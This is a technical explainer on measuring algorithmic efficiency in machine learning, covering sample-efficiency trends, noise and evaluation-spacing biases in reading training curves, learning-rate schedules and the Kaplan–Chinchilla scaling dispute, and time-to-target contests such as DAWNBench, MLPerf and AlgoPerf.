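Dorner's study covers many more systems, but it counts samples instead of FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a sample is one moment of its experience, such as one frame of a video game. Dorner defined a method's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needed to reach a given score, so doubling sample efficiency halves the samples needed. Because results in this field are hard to reproduce, Dorner searched systematically for papers with usable curves instead of rerunning experiments.

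At each publication date, Dorner took the fewest samples that any method published so far had needed, and fitted an exponential trend to that series. The crossing was the first touch, with interpolation where the plot was coarse. The study covered three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Input to the program | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median score relative to a professional player | Screen images | 10 to 18 months |
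| Five simulated walking, running and hopping robots | Exact positions and movements | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Four tasks in a simulated control suite | Images | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

Dorner considers the last group the least reliable because the control suite dated only from 2018. If the five-month trend for one of its walking tasks continued, an agent would be able to learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, so the trend cannot last.

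On Atari, the doubling time depends on which older program supplies the target. It is 11 months with DQN, the 2015 program that started the series, 10 months with an improved version called Double DQN, 15 months with Dueling DQN, and 18 months with C51, a stronger program from 2017. A higher target can also give a shorter doubling time, as it did for all five simulated robots, each of which Dorner tested at two scores. The hopping robot's doubling time was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. On the control suite's running task, the higher target gave the longer doubling time, 9.2 months at a score of 800 compared with 3.7 months at 400.

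The choice of fit can matter more than the choice of target. The 18 months for C51 is based on a series in which the record changed only once in three years. Fitting only the dates when the record improved gives 1.2 months, while fitting the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 gives 43 months. Dorner found that the choice of fit mattered much less elsewhere. For DQN, for example, the same two alternatives give 8 and 12 months.

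The number of frames needed to match DQN on Atari fell between 2015 and 2020. Using the totals for whole runs would have shown a rise instead, because the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase.

None of these doubling times can be used as a halving time for compute, because a program can learn more from each sample by updating its weights on it several times, which takes more FLOP. For example, retuning Rainbow to learn from few samples cut the number of samples it needed more than tenfold but multiplied the compute per sample by up to 32. Dorner thought most improvements needed much less extra compute than that, but did not measure it.

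Several of the problems that Dorner describes come from the curves. Random fluctuations in the score affect when it first reaches the target. Some plots were too coarse near zero, and others stopped below the score in question. The papers often did not make clear how the programs had been tested. Two papers gave incompatible curves for one program, PlaNet. In one, all but the worst 5% of results in a running task were above 600 points after about a million steps, while in the other the average stayed below 524 for all five million steps.

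Dorner also found that the Atari curves for nearly all programs stayed below the final scores in the same papers. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, since it would make some curves end too high and others too low. The published final scores are for the best version of each program, which may explain part of the gap. The shortfall was second largest for DQN, the baseline, which Dorner warns could make progress look faster than it was.

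Missing curves could push the estimate the other way. Only 13 programs had Atari curves detailed enough to include. MuZero, a 2019 program with a median score of 731% of the professional player's after 200 million frames, was not among them. However, Dorner noted that nobody had improved the Atari record since 2018. A later version of one paper mentioned 10,000 practice steps that earlier versions may have left out of their curves, but adding them changed the doubling times by at most 0.3 months.

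### Why the first touch comes too early

On a noisy curve, the first evaluation to reach the target often comes before the underlying trend reaches it, because many earlier evaluations each have some chance of getting there through random error. Suppose the true score rises by 0.1 points per evaluation, and each evaluation adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Four evaluations before the true crossing, the true score is 0.4 points short, and a single evaluation has a 21% chance of reaching the target. Ten evaluations before the crossing, the chance is about 2%.

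Count evaluations from the true crossing, so that j = −4 means four evaluations before it. The probability that no evaluation up to number k has touched the target is

P(no touch by k) = ∏ Φ(−0.2 j), taken over all j ≤ k,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.2 is the rise per evaluation divided by the noise. The product is 0.59 at k = −5 and 0.47 at k = −4, so the median first touch comes four evaluations early. There is an 87% chance that it comes at least one evaluation early.

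This matters more when the crossing comes early in the run. Four evaluations are 2% of the compute if the true crossing is at evaluation 200, but 20% if it is at evaluation 20. In the second case, an efficiency factor of 8 becomes 10. For a gain measured over three years, that change shortens the halving time from 12 months to just under 11. The baseline has no matching error to cancel this one, because its compute is usually that of the whole run.

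Evaluating more often makes the first touch a worse estimate of the crossing point. With ten times as many evaluations and the same independent noise, the median first touch comes about nine of the original evaluation intervals too early, because there are ten times as many chances for a lucky result. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints share some of their error, which reduces the effect.

The stricter rule, which requires the score to stay above the target, records the crossing too late instead of too early. In the same example, the last evaluation below the target typically comes four evaluations after the true crossing, so the recorded crossing is about five evaluations late. On a straight stretch of curve, averaging the positions of the first evaluation to reach the target and the last one below it removes most of the bias.

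Symmetrical smoothing also helps. Averaging each score with the four before it and the four after it cuts the noise from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the estimated crossing is then within half an evaluation of the true one on average. Many published plots instead average each score only with earlier ones, which makes the curve lag the true score, by four evaluations if the average covers nine.

The bias grows when researchers track a record across many papers. If ten equally good methods each have a random error of 10% in their crossing points, the lowest of the ten readings is about 15% too low on average. A single bad reading can remain the record for years, as Dorner suspected had happened with C51.

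Random errors of 10% in a crossing point are realistic. *AIBench Training* (2020) reports that, across repeated runs of the same model, the number of epochs needed to reach a fixed target had a standard deviation of 1% of the mean for image classification, 9% for translation, 12% for speech recognition and 24% for image captioning. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* found that only three in five reruns of one fast DAWNBench entry reached the target accuracy. Even when a published curve crosses the target, other runs of the same setup may not.

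To reduce the effect of noise, MLPerf requires entrants to run each image task five times and every other task ten times, then drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest. It also sets targets close to the best achievable score, partly because scores fluctuate much more early in training. Mattson and colleagues plotted five runs of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting point, and the first 30 epochs were the noisiest. Someone measuring progress since an older model can't choose the target, because the old model's score sets it. ResNet-50 passed AlexNet's score at epoch 8, in the noisy period. The curve is steep there, which helps because the error in the crossing is roughly the noise divided by the slope.

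### Why sparse evaluations err the other way

If the developers evaluated the model rarely, the first evaluation at or above the target can come well after the true crossing. Without noise, the delay averages half the interval between evaluations and can be almost the whole interval. If a model crosses the target at 21% of its run but the developers evaluated it only every 10% of the run, it appears to cross at 30%, which overstates the crossing compute by 43%.

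When developers save checkpoints at doublings of compute, the first checkpoint above the target can come at almost twice the true crossing compute, and typically comes at about 1.4 times. That typical error is half a halving, which matters a good deal in a comparison that spans only three or four halvings.

Interpolating between evaluations removes most of this error. Where the curve is too uneven for that, the last evaluation below the target and the first one above it still bound the crossing point for that run. Frequent evaluation keeps the error small without interpolation. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, in which the program must measure the loss every 125 steps. The baseline run in a similar task takes 3,325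 steps, and at that length a 125-step interval makes the recorded crossing at most 4% late.

The two biases cancel, on average, when the score rises between evaluations by about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise. The first touch tends to be early if evaluations are closer together than this and late if they are farther apart. A researcher who can estimate the slope and the noise from the plot can therefore tell whether a reading is likely to be early or late.

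### Fixed targets and finished models

Most of the curve-reading evidence described so far dates from 2020 and 2021 and concerns systems that are small by current standards. Later estimates mostly start from finished models. Ho and colleagues compare Dorner's curves with the method of Erdil and Besiroglu, who fitted a statistical model instead, and take the second approach in their own estimate for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for pairs of models with similar capability and different total compute. One pair is Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out about a month later and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute.

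The old readings may also not carry over to larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it estimates, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move from LSTM networks to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Seq2Seq was an LSTM, so the factor of 61 for translation measures the move to the Transformer at only one fairly small scale. Much of the paper's attribution rests on extrapolation.

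Researchers increasingly compare training methods through contests that fix a target score in advance and measure the time to reach it. Dahl and colleagues proposed AlgoPerf, in which entrants use the same hardware to reach set scores on several tasks. They argue that any target is somewhat arbitrary, so it is all the more important to agree on one before comparing methods. The version in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) has nine tasks, each with a target and a time limit. For example, ResNet-50 must reach an error rate of 22.6% within a basic limit of about 14 hours.

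*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) still uses the first-touch rule. Its AI agents try to reduce the number of steps a small language model needs to reach the speedrun's loss of 3.28. The test program stops at the first step where the measured loss is low enough, so a lucky measurement counts as progress. The speedrun version with a check every 125 steps instead adjusts for overshoot by crediting a run with about 20 seconds for each 0.001 of loss below 3.28, down to a floor of 3.25.

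Times from these contests do not convert directly into FLOP. The speedrun record fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a factor of 28, according to *Aster* (2026). The last 1.6 seconds of that reduction came from refining low-level chip code, loading data into memory more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations. Only the last change clearly reduces the number of operations, so estimating the speedrun's compute would still require the step count and the FLOP per step.

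## Why does a long run reach the target later than a run planned for it?

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually scores worse than the final model of a shorter run that used the same compute. The baseline's score comes from a finished model, so an unfinished checkpoint of the newer model needs extra compute to match it. That makes the crossing compute too high, the efficiency factor too low and the halving time too long. Averaging scores removes most of the error from evaluation noise, but it doesn't remove this error, which pushes the reading in only one direction.

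Most of this error comes from the learning-rate schedule, because much of a run's final gain arrives only when the rate falls.

### What lowering the learning rate does

Each step estimates which way to move the weights from a small batch of examples, so the estimate contains random error. The learning rate scales that error along with the useful part of the step.

A model with a single weight w and loss ½hw² has its minimum loss at w = 0. If the learning rate is η and each estimate of the slope has a random error with standard deviation σ, the weight keeps jittering around zero, and its loss stays above the minimum by about ησ²/4 on average. Cutting the rate tenfold cuts this excess tenfold, but using the lower rate from the start would make the weight approach zero ten times more slowly. A good schedule therefore starts with a high rate and lowers it near the end of the run.

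Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Through the River* (2025) describes weights that swing between the sides of a valley while the learning rate is high and reach the valley floor when it drops. The loss then falls sharply. Before the learning rate drops, the loss curve looks fairly flat, so it is hard to tell how good the finished model would be.

Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared a model's weights just before and just after the learning rate came down. The loss fell smoothly along the straight line from the first set of weights to the second, so the better model was close by, in the same dip of the loss surface.

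### Step, cosine and linear schedules

Most schedules begin with a warm-up and differ in how they bring the rate down from its peak. A cosine schedule for a run of T steps sets the rate at step t to

η_t = ½ η_max (1 + cos(π(t − 1)/T)),

which falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Developers of language models often stop the decline at a tenth of the peak. A linear schedule lowers the rate in a straight line to zero. A step schedule cuts it abruptly, as AlexNet's did every 30 epochs. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses a step schedule for language models that holds the peak for 80% of the run, then divides it by √10 for a tenth of the run and by 10 for the last tenth. A newer alternative holds the rate constant and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown.

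The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, ignoring warm-up.

| Schedule | 20% of the run | 50% | 75% | 95% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (80%, 10%, 10%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosine to zero | 90 | 50 | 15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Linear to zero | 80 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Constant, 20% linear cooldown | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

A run with a cosine learning-rate schedule planned for 100 units of compute is still at 90% of its peak learning rate after 20 units, while a run planned for 20 units would have reached zero by then. If the longer run crosses the target score at 20 units, that score comes from a model whose weights are still fluctuating.

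A step schedule or a late cooldown can also make a run reach the target just after the learning rate falls, whatever the network, as at epoch 31 in the AlexNet study.

### The Chinchilla test

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained a model for a fixed number of steps with cosine learning-rate schedules planned for runs 1.1 to 5 times as long, then repeated the test with a second number of steps. Stopping a cosine schedule early is the same as taking a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run. The last column below follows from their schedule, in which the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak.

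| Planned length divided by actual length | Equivalent point in the longer run | Learning rate at the stop (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 12 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 19 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 2 | 50% | 55 |
| 5 | 20% | 91 |

The loss was noticeably worse once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. For a run that crosses its target at the stopping point, the first column is the overshoot factor, so readings with a factor above 1.25 are suspect. The invented run in the first section has a factor of 5 and belongs in the bottom row.

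Another of their experiments supports a similar limit. They trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four schedule lengths spanning a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 compute values, the run with the lowest loss was in the last 15% of its training.

### Does this explain the disagreement with Kaplan?

Hoffmann and colleagues used this effect to explain why their advice differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper had guided the design of GPT-3. Both papers looked for the model size N that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget C, and both found that N ∝ Cᵃ. Kaplan's value of a was 0.73, so a tenfold budget meant training a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's was about 0.5, so model size and data should grow by the same factor.

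Kaplan's team trained every model on a schedule planned for about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this overstated the loss of short runs, which contributed to the team's preference for larger models over more data.

Later tests don't support much of this explanation. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected the procedure one piece at a time. These are their exponents on one of two datasets:

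| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the FLOP of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match a cosine decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Constant rate instead, with batch size and other settings tuned to model size | 0.50 |

Matching the decay to the run moved the exponent by 0.03, about a tenth of the gap. The share of the gap assigned to each correction depends on the order in which they are made. But the last row reaches Hoffmann's exponent without decay, so decay is not needed to reach it.

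Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the same with much smaller models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. One run per size with no learning-rate decay gave the same exponent as six cosine runs per size. They attribute most of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Kaplan's raw data are not public and uses Porian's reruns instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation, that Kaplan's result came from using losses taken early in training.

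Mid-run checkpoints are unreliable for estimating the compute at which a model first reaches a target score. If a learning rate that has not yet decayed raises the loss by a similar amount for every model size, the best size stays the same, but every model reaches the target later than it would in a run planned for it. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially and that the benefit grew with the compute budget.

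Their results also show that warm-up can cause a delay. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, because the team sized it for a very long run. At small budgets, the best number of training tokens was close to or below the number used for warm-up. Shortening the warm-up lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets and made little difference at the largest. When a long run crosses a target early in its schedule, it can therefore do so later than a run planned for that target, both because its warm-up is longer and because its learning rate has not yet fallen.

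### A constant rate and a short cooldown

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that developers have moved towards constant-rate schedules because a cosine schedule needs a planned length, whereas the cooldown in a constant-rate schedule can begin at any point.

Hägele and colleagues tested whether training at a constant learning rate gives a worse result than a cosine schedule. They trained a 210-million-parameter language model at a constant rate, then lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps. With the peak rate tuned for each schedule, the result matched the best cosine run almost exactly at several training lengths. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak.

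Cooldowns longer than about 20% of the run gave little further improvement, and in long runs a smaller share was enough. For example, in a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5%) almost matched the cosine schedule. The number of cooldown steps seems to matter more than their share of the run. The shape of the cooldown also matters a little. A learning rate that drops steeply at first and then levels off did consistently better than one that falls in a straight line.

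The two schedules also gave similar benchmark scores. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.26 across eight benchmarks with a cosine schedule and 46.20 with a constant learning rate and linear cooldown. During the cooldown, scores rose on some benchmarks, such as MMLU (school and professional subjects), but showed no clear improvement on others, such as OpenBookQA (science questions). The error in a mid-run crossing may therefore be large for one benchmark and small for another in the same run.

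### What optimisation theory predicts

In January 2025, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, showed that a bound from the theory of simple, bowl-shaped problems reproduces these loss curves, including the sudden drop. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G a limit on the size of the gradients (the slopes that set each step), and T the number of steps. With a well-chosen constant rate, the expected excess loss after T steps is at most

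(DG/√T) · √(1 + H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1) ≈ ln T + 0.58.

A linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps removes the term that grows with ln T, and for long runs the bound is about 2.7 · DG/√T. At 50,000 steps, the constant-rate bound is 3.5 · DG/√T. A constant-rate run would need about 1.8 times as many steps to match the bound of a 50,000-step cooled run, and about 2.3 times as many to match that of a million-step cooled run. This agrees with Porian's finding that decay helps more in larger runs.

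Both ratios compare upper bounds on the loss rather than measured losses. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss surface, whereas language models use an adaptive method called AdamW and their loss surfaces are not bowl-shaped. But the drop also appears in a lower bound and in a toy problem with two variables, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

### How large is the error?

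*IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, gives a final training loss of 3.125 for a cosine run and 3.188 for a constant-rate run without a cooldown, a gap of 0.063.

Converting this into compute requires the slope of the loss curve. Schaipp and colleagues found that lowering the loss by 0.01 took about 6% more training for runs of 10 billion tokens and 7% more for runs of 20 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

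L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

gives nearly the same figures. At that slope, a gap of 0.063 is worth about 50% more training, so a crossing read from the constant-rate curve would be about 1.5 times too high. In the invented example, where the efficiency factor was 8 over two years, correcting for this would raise it to 12 and shorten the halving time from 8 months to 6.7.

The figure of 1.5 is rough, partly because the slope and the gap come from different models. All of *IMU-1*'s losses are multiples of 1/64, which suggests they were rounded, and rounding alone would allow a figure anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. In the same test, a 10% cooldown ended at a higher loss than no cooldown, which is probably noise.

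The error could be larger in big runs. By Hoffmann's law, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes 6% more data at 10 billion tokens but about 20% more at 500 billion, because the curve has flattened. If the loss gap between models with and without learning-rate decay stays the same or grows with scale, a bigger run will overstate the compute needed to reach the target by a larger percentage. For a cosine run, the error should be close to zero in the last fifth of the schedule and approach the figure for a constant learning rate near the beginning.

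### Reading the target from cooled branches

A researcher can avoid most of this error with little extra compute by training one long run at a constant learning rate, saving checkpoints, and running a separate cooldown from each of several checkpoints. Each cooldown produces a finished model with a known total compute. The researcher then uses the scores of these models, instead of the main run's curve, to estimate the compute needed to reach the target.

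Suppose the researcher wants finished models at 25, 50 and 100 units of compute, with a 20% cooldown for each.

| Finished model | Shared constant-rate part | Cooldown | New compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0 to 80 | 80 to 100 | 100 |
| 50 units | 0 to 40 | 40 to 50 | 10 |
| 25 units | 0 to 20 | 20 to 25 | 5 |

One long run with a separate cooldown for each length takes 115 units in total, compared with 175 for three separate runs. Each extra length adds only its own cooldown, so the saving grows with the number of lengths. Hägele and colleagues estimate that the Chinchilla experiments would have needed 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP with 10% cooldowns instead of 5.6 × 10²³. Porian's team used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the experiments with a cosine schedule fitted to each run, compared with 1.5 × 10²⁰ for those with a fixed schedule.

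If the three finished models score 67, 71 and 75 and the target is 70, interpolating on the logarithm of compute gives an estimate of 25 × 2^0.75, or about 42 units, to reach the target. The main run, at its high learning rate, might not reach 70 until about 63 units. To check the estimate, the researcher can start another cooldown at about 34 units and end it at 42, which uses 8 more units.

The branches share one learning rate, which introduces a smaller error. In the theory, the best constant rate falls as 1/√T, so the best rate for 100 units is half the best rate for 25. A rate tuned for the long run makes the short branches perform somewhat worse than they could. Schaipp and colleagues measured the reverse case, extending a rate tuned for 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Lowering the rate partway by the factor the theory suggests improved the loss by only about 0.01, equivalent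 to 6 to 7% of the training.

A fixed 20% cooldown also falls slightly short of the best schedule. In another test, a 50,000-step run with a retuned learning rate that declined linearly over almost the whole run ended at a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. By Hoffmann's law, that difference equals the gain from about 6% more training. The cooled branches therefore still overstate the minimum compute, but by much less than the uncooled curve does.

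### Averaging and schedule-free training

Branching still requires extra training. Some methods aim to make every point of a run usable as it stands.

The simplest remedy is to average the weights of recent checkpoints. If the weights are swinging from side to side, their average lies nearer the middle. Hägele and colleagues averaged over windows of 500 steps and found that windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging greatly improved the constant-rate checkpoints, but they still did not match a cooldown. It did better on a cosine run, where the averaged mid-run checkpoints largely matched the losses of shorter cosine runs planned to end at those points.

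Schedule-free optimisers build the averaging into the training method, so the learning rate never has to fall. In the 2024 tests by Hägele and colleagues, the result depended heavily on two momentum settings, which control how much each step follows the direction of earlier ones. One pair of values made the loss rise towards the end of the run, while another brought it close to the loss of the cooled runs, which still did as well or better.

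Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested a related group of methods that choose the overall size of the learning rate automatically. Across eight AlgoPerf benchmark tasks, the methods still needed a planned training length or something equivalent to get good results, so they don't make mid-run checkpoints usable. The *Anytime Pretraining* result described earlier was more favourable.

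Defazio (2026) acknowledges in *ScheduleFree+* that strong results for schedule-free language-model training had come only at small scale. The paper adds fixes for larger models and batches and reports that the new method greatly outperforms constant-rate training with a final decay. Its lead over the best schedules was 31% at 1,000 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20. Defazio describes the method as most effective in long runs, so the advantage may be much smaller at the ratios where most targets are crossed. The result also comes from the method's own developer.

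Schedule-free training also has to be used from the start. For a model that is already trained, weight averaging can correct the curve if the developers saved enough neighbouring checkpoints.

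## What do reruns that stop at the target measure?

An early-stopped rerun keeps the original settings, so it measures the crossing compute, which a good training curve would already have shown. A replanned run that reaches the target sets an upper limit on the minimum compute needed, and shorter runs that also reach it can lower that limit.

An early-stopped rerun is still worth doing when no curve survives from the long run. The researcher can evaluate often, use the same test as the baseline, and repeat the run with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples). But the rerun keeps the long run's schedule, so it reaches the target just as late as the long run did, and repeating it doesn't fix that.

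### How much the planned length matters

Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 for runs of 186,666 steps and again for runs of 233,333 steps, trying the same 100 settings both times. The same setting did best at both lengths, and they trained with it 20 more times at each. The final error rate was between 22.4% and 23.0%, depending on the seed, with a median of 22.7% for the shorter run and 22.6% for the longer one.

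The longer run used 25% more compute to gain 0.1 points, much less than the gap between a lucky and an unlucky seed. At the same step count, it scored lower than the shorter run because its learning rate was falling more slowly. Rerunning it and stopping at the target score would have shown it reaching the target near the end of the run, but not that a run 20% shorter could do nearly as well.

Dahl and colleagues argue that most published results resemble the longer run, since researchers who want the best possible score train for plenty of steps. Baselines can also be trained for more steps than they need to reach their scores, as AlexNet was.

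Common training methods often do best at some intermediate length, according to Kasimbeg and colleagues. A researcher looking for the minimum compute therefore has to try several lengths, each with its own schedule.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient budget

The search goes as follows:

1. Fix the target, the test and a rule for passing, such as "the median of three runs reaches the target".
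2. Start with a budget that should pass. The crossing compute of the long run is a sensible choice, because a run planned for that budget will usually beat the long run's checkpoint.
3. Halve the budget, replanning the schedule each time, until the runs miss the target. The minimum then lies between the last budget that passed and the first that missed.
4. Try the geometric mean of those two budgets, and repeat until the gap is about as small as the noise between seeds.

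Bisecting on a geometric scale narrows a gap of a factor of 2 to 1.41, then 1.19, then 1.09.

In the invented example from the first section, the newer method's long run crossed 70 points at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the search starts there, with three seeds for each budget:

| Budget (10²² FLOP) | Final scores | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73.6, 74.0, 74.3 | 74.0 | Pass |
| 10 | 69.8, 70.3, 70.6 | 70.3 | Pass |
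| 5 | 65.2, 65.7, 66.1 | 65.7 | Miss |
| 7.1 | 67.8, 68.2, 68.9 | 68.2 | Miss |
| 8.4 | 68.9, 69.3, 70.1 | 69.3 | Miss |

The smallest budget that reached the target is 10²³ FLOP, half the crossing compute. Using this budget instead shortens the halving time from 8 months to 6. Interpolating between the medians just below and just above the target gives 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, which barely changes the 6-month result.

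The pass rule matters a little more. If a single good run were enough, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP would pass, and the halving time would be 5.6 months. Under that rule, adding seeds can lower the compute estimate but never raise it, much as evaluating a run more often makes it appear to reach the target earlier.

The 15 runs in the table use 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, one and a half times the compute of the original long run. Few people can repeat that for a large model. If only the run length needs to change, cooled branches from one constant-rate run give a similar answer with much less compute.

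Noise between seeds limits how precise the search can usefully be. Near the target in this example, the score rises by about 4 points when the budget doubles, and seeds differ by about half a point, so the budget at which a single run just reaches the target is uncertain by roughly 9%. On a flatter curve, the same noise makes that budget much more uncertain. In the ResNet-50 test, 25% more compute changed the median by 0.1 points, while individual runs varied over a range of 0.6 points. Reliably telling the two training lengths apart would take about 15 to 20 runs at each.

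A shorter run may miss the target only because its settings were wrong for that length. It may need a higher learning rate and often a smaller network, so a search that changes only the number of steps can stop too early.

### Tuning one side of the comparison

Rainbow's more than tenfold gain in sample efficiency on Atari games came from retuning. Its developers first tested it in 2017 with settings chosen for long training. Other researchers later retuned it for short training, mainly by updating the network more often per unit of game experience. Because the program was essentially the same, Dorner took the gain as a sign of renewed interest in learning from few samples, with little conceptual progress.

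Dorner thought similar gains were plausible for other programs that reuse stored experience, including the DQN baseline. Comparing the retuned Rainbow with a DQN that has not been retuned counts the tenfold gain from tuning as progress and adds 3.3 halvings, but the gain would cancel if retuning improved DQN equally. Dorner relied on published curves, so could not tune anything, and warned that the trend would be distorted if researchers had come to care more about sample efficiency over time. This had "arguably happened", although the early results did not look badly out of line with the fitted trends.

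AlgoPerf, the contest for training methods introduced earlier, is a cleaner example. The organisers' 2026 report, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tests 100 settings for each of several methods on nine tasks. A method's score is its speed in reaching the targets divided by the speed needed to reach them exactly at the time limit. Each method gets one score using the single setting that works best across all the tasks, and another using the best setting for each task.

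NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, scored 0.99 with a single setting and 1.51 when tuned for each task. Muon, a newer method that processes whole matrices of weights at once, scored 0.93 and 1.97. The possible comparisons between them are:

| What is tuned for each task | Muon's speed relative to NAdamW |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.94 |
| Muon only | 2.0 |
| NAdamW only | 0.61 |
| Both | 1.3 |

The newer method looks slightly worse than the older one when researchers tune neither, and twice as fast when they tune only the newer one. Tuning both gives a gain of about 30%. This is the fairest of the three figures, but it is rough because it averages very different tasks and includes projected times for some runs that had not reached the target. Muon also has more settings to tune, so 100 trials explore them less thoroughly.

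Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW twice, with 20 trials each time, drawing settings first from a narrow range and then from a broad one that contained it. ResNet-50's median error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. Both ranges looked reasonable in advance, so anyone who picked the broad one for a rival method would have weakened that method without noticing.

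They conclude that two results are comparable only if researchers tuned both for the same goal, either to reach a fixed score quickly or to get the best score from a fixed budget. A baseline taken from an old paper was almost always tuned the second way. In the invented example, replanning only the newer run gives an efficiency factor of 16. If replanning the baseline too would let it reach 70 points with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁴, the factor falls to 10 and the halving time rises from 6 months to 7.2.

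### Contests that fix the target

Entrants in a time-to-target contest have a strong incentive to choose the best run length and settings, so they do the budget search for the researcher. The contest's measurement depends on which factors the organisers hold constant.

DAWNBench set a target of 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet and let entrants use any model on any hardware. Dorner collected its results for October 2017 to September 2018. The 184-fold cut in cost described earlier shrinks to 88-fold if the comparison starts from another early entry that cost $1,113. A different entry cut the training time 808-fold, from more than ten days to 18 minutes, but the cost only a little over ninefold, so its hardware must have cost about 90 times as much per hour.

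| Measure | Improvement | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, fastest entry | 808× | 11 months | 1.1 months |
| Dollars, cheapest entry | 88× to 184× | 11 months | 1.5 to 1.7 months |
| Dollars, fastest entry | 9× | 11 months | 3.5 months |
| FLOP, by Hernandez and Brown's estimate | 10× | 4 years | 14 months |

All four rows concern nearly the same accuracy on the same photographs. The time and dollar figures start from entries that nobody had yet tried hard to make fast or cheap, so they include the easy savings made in the first year.

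MLPerf Training has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use a procedure mathematically equivalent to a reference program, so improvements come almost entirely from hardware and software. In the open division, entrants may change the model, the training method and the hardware. Dahl and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger machine, and that entrants may use a different, specially tuned method for every task.

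AlgoPerf's organisers designed it to isolate the effect of the training method. They fix the hardware, models and data, and entrants write only the parts of the program that update the weights, select the training examples and set the batch size.

To set each task's target, the organisers gave four standard training methods 200 tuning trials each, with three quarters of the time that entrants would later get. They took the best of these 800 trials, repeated it 20 times with different seeds, and used the median result as the target. Using the median prevents one lucky run from setting a target that can't be reliably repeated. Even the settings that produced the target therefore reach it in only about half of runs of that length.

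An entry that doesn't reach the target within the time limit receives an infinite time for that run. Contestants repeat the runs and the organisers take the median time, so an entry fails a task if most of its runs miss the target. An entry more than four times slower than the fastest also gets no credit for the task.

### The 2026 AlgoPerf results

The 2026 results cover a track in which each method must use a single setting for all nine tasks, and any further tuning counts as training time. Of 13 entries, Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568, where 1 would mean it was fastest on every task. It reached six of the nine targets. No entry reached more than six, and none reached the target for ResNet-50.

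The runner-up was called AdEMAMix, after a newer method, but was really a well-tuned AdamW, because the method's distinctive feature was supposed to switch on gradually over 500,000 steps and the tasks run for about 8,000 to 113,000. An entry that did use the feature came twelfth.

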